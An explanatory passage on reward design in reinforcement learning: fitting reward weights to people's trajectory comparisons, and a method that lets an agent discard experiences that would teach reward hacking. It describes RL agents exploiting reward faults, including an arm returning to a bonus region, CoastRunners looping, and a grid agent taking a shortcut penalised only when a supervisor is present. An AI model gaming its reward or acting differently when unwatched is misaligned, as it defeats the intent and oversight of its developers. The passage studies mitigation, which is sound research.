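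The six participants who had the coefficient reported a 30 percent lower workload than the others, who could have got the same information by counting the mismatched pairs themselves. Having the comparison as a single number apparently made it easier to use. The six still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

To save this labour, the team had a program search for the weights. The coefficient itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, so gradual adjustment cannot follow it. The program instead maximises a smooth version, the average over all pairs of

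y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharp the curve is. When the reward gets a pair badly wrong, the curve is almost flat, so a mistaken answer from the person has little pull on the weights. The usual loss for learning from comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model, keeps pulling hard on such pairs.

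On the lunar lander, agents trained with rewards learned by the new method landed successfully 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the usual loss. That difference was not significant, and the simulator's default reward achieved 100 percent. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the team used 1,429 comparisons based on lap times to teach a preference for speed. The new method produced average laps of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the usual loss and 276.0 for the default reward. Rewards learned from a preference for aggressive driving led to more collisions than the default reward but no better finishing positions.

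The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, the coefficient from 12 trajectories (66 pairs) agreed closely with the one from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted people's later preferences reliably only with enough comparisons. Its search collected just ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient was unlikely to have helped much.

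The method addresses wrong optima only if the trajectories include the bad behaviour. A person would rank a flipped Lego brick below a stacked one, but a person or an earlier agent must first produce the flip. Muslimani and colleagues therefore collect trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. The coefficient cannot free an agent from a local optimum, but it can help to identify one by showing that the reward ranks the behaviours correctly. A person may immediately reject behaviour that exploits a loophole, but changing the reward's weights will not lower that behaviour's return if no term registers the trick.

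### An agent that screens its own experience

The remaining method works during training. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), the agent checks whether learning from a new experience would lead to behaviour that scores badly under its current estimate of what is valuable. The agent starts with a set of experiences that contain no hacking. One neural network learns from these to predict the reward at each step, and another learns to predict the later return. Together they estimate how good a policy is.

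When the reward for a new step differs noticeably from the prediction, the program copies the agent twice. One copy trains for a fixed number of updates with the new experience and the other trains without it. The program then runs both copies and scores them with the agent's current networks, which stay frozen during the comparison. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent keeps the experience. Otherwise the program discards it and restarts the episode.

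The team tested this on three simulated robots, after adding a fault to each one's reward that random movements would seldom trigger.

| Robot | Added fault | Training time compared with the ordinary algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a two-segment arm | Bonus of 50 when the tip stays in one small region for 15 steps | 1.8 times |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Bonus of ten times the contact force when it hits the ground hard at speed | 3.0 times |
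| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot | Bonus when its front tip dips low at speed | 4.2 times |

In Reacher, for example, the target sometimes lies inside the special region, so an arm that correctly reaches for it receives the 50 points. An ordinary agent then learns to return to that region in every episode, wherever the target is. With the check, the copy that trains on the bonus also learns to go there. But the frozen networks were never trained on the bonus, so they score this copy by its distance from the target, and it loses the comparison.

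Over ten training runs per robot, agents with the check performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. But two of the Ant runs and one of the HalfCheetah runs ended below the worst run with the true reward. HalfCheetah's average was also slightly lower, and the team suspects that the check rejected some harmless experiences.

A simpler method without the check did nearly as well on the robots. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward predictor after the initial stage and trained the agent on its predictions. This matched training on the true reward on all three robots and in two of the four grid tasks. The robot results therefore provide little evidence about the value of the check itself. The strongest evidence for it comes from a grid task in which a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Agents trained with the frozen predictor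 learned to take the shortcut, while agents trained with the check did not.

The team also reports conditions under which the check fails or weakens:

- Without the initial set of clean experiences, the agent hacked its reward just as the ordinary one did.
- When the number of supervisors on the screen rose from one to ten, the check caught harmful experiences less consistently, although the change was purely visual.
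- In a task where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, the check worked only when the program scored the copies with a model of the world that the bucket did not affect.
- When the test runs were too short, an agent that stood still and collected a false reward could score higher than one that had to cross poor ground to reach a better one.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning* is best suited to loopholes that appear after the agent has formed a reasonable estimate of what the task is worth. It does not help an agent that is stuck in a local optimum, since discarding experiences gives it nothing new to try. It also leaves a wrong optimum in place if the early experiences already include the faulty reward. Opryshko and colleagues give CoastRunners as an example, because a predictor trained to assign value to the items along the course would also assign high value to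 collecting them for ever. The Lego arm's flipping would probably have passed the check too, because its initial experiences would have included accidental flips that earned the reward for grasping.
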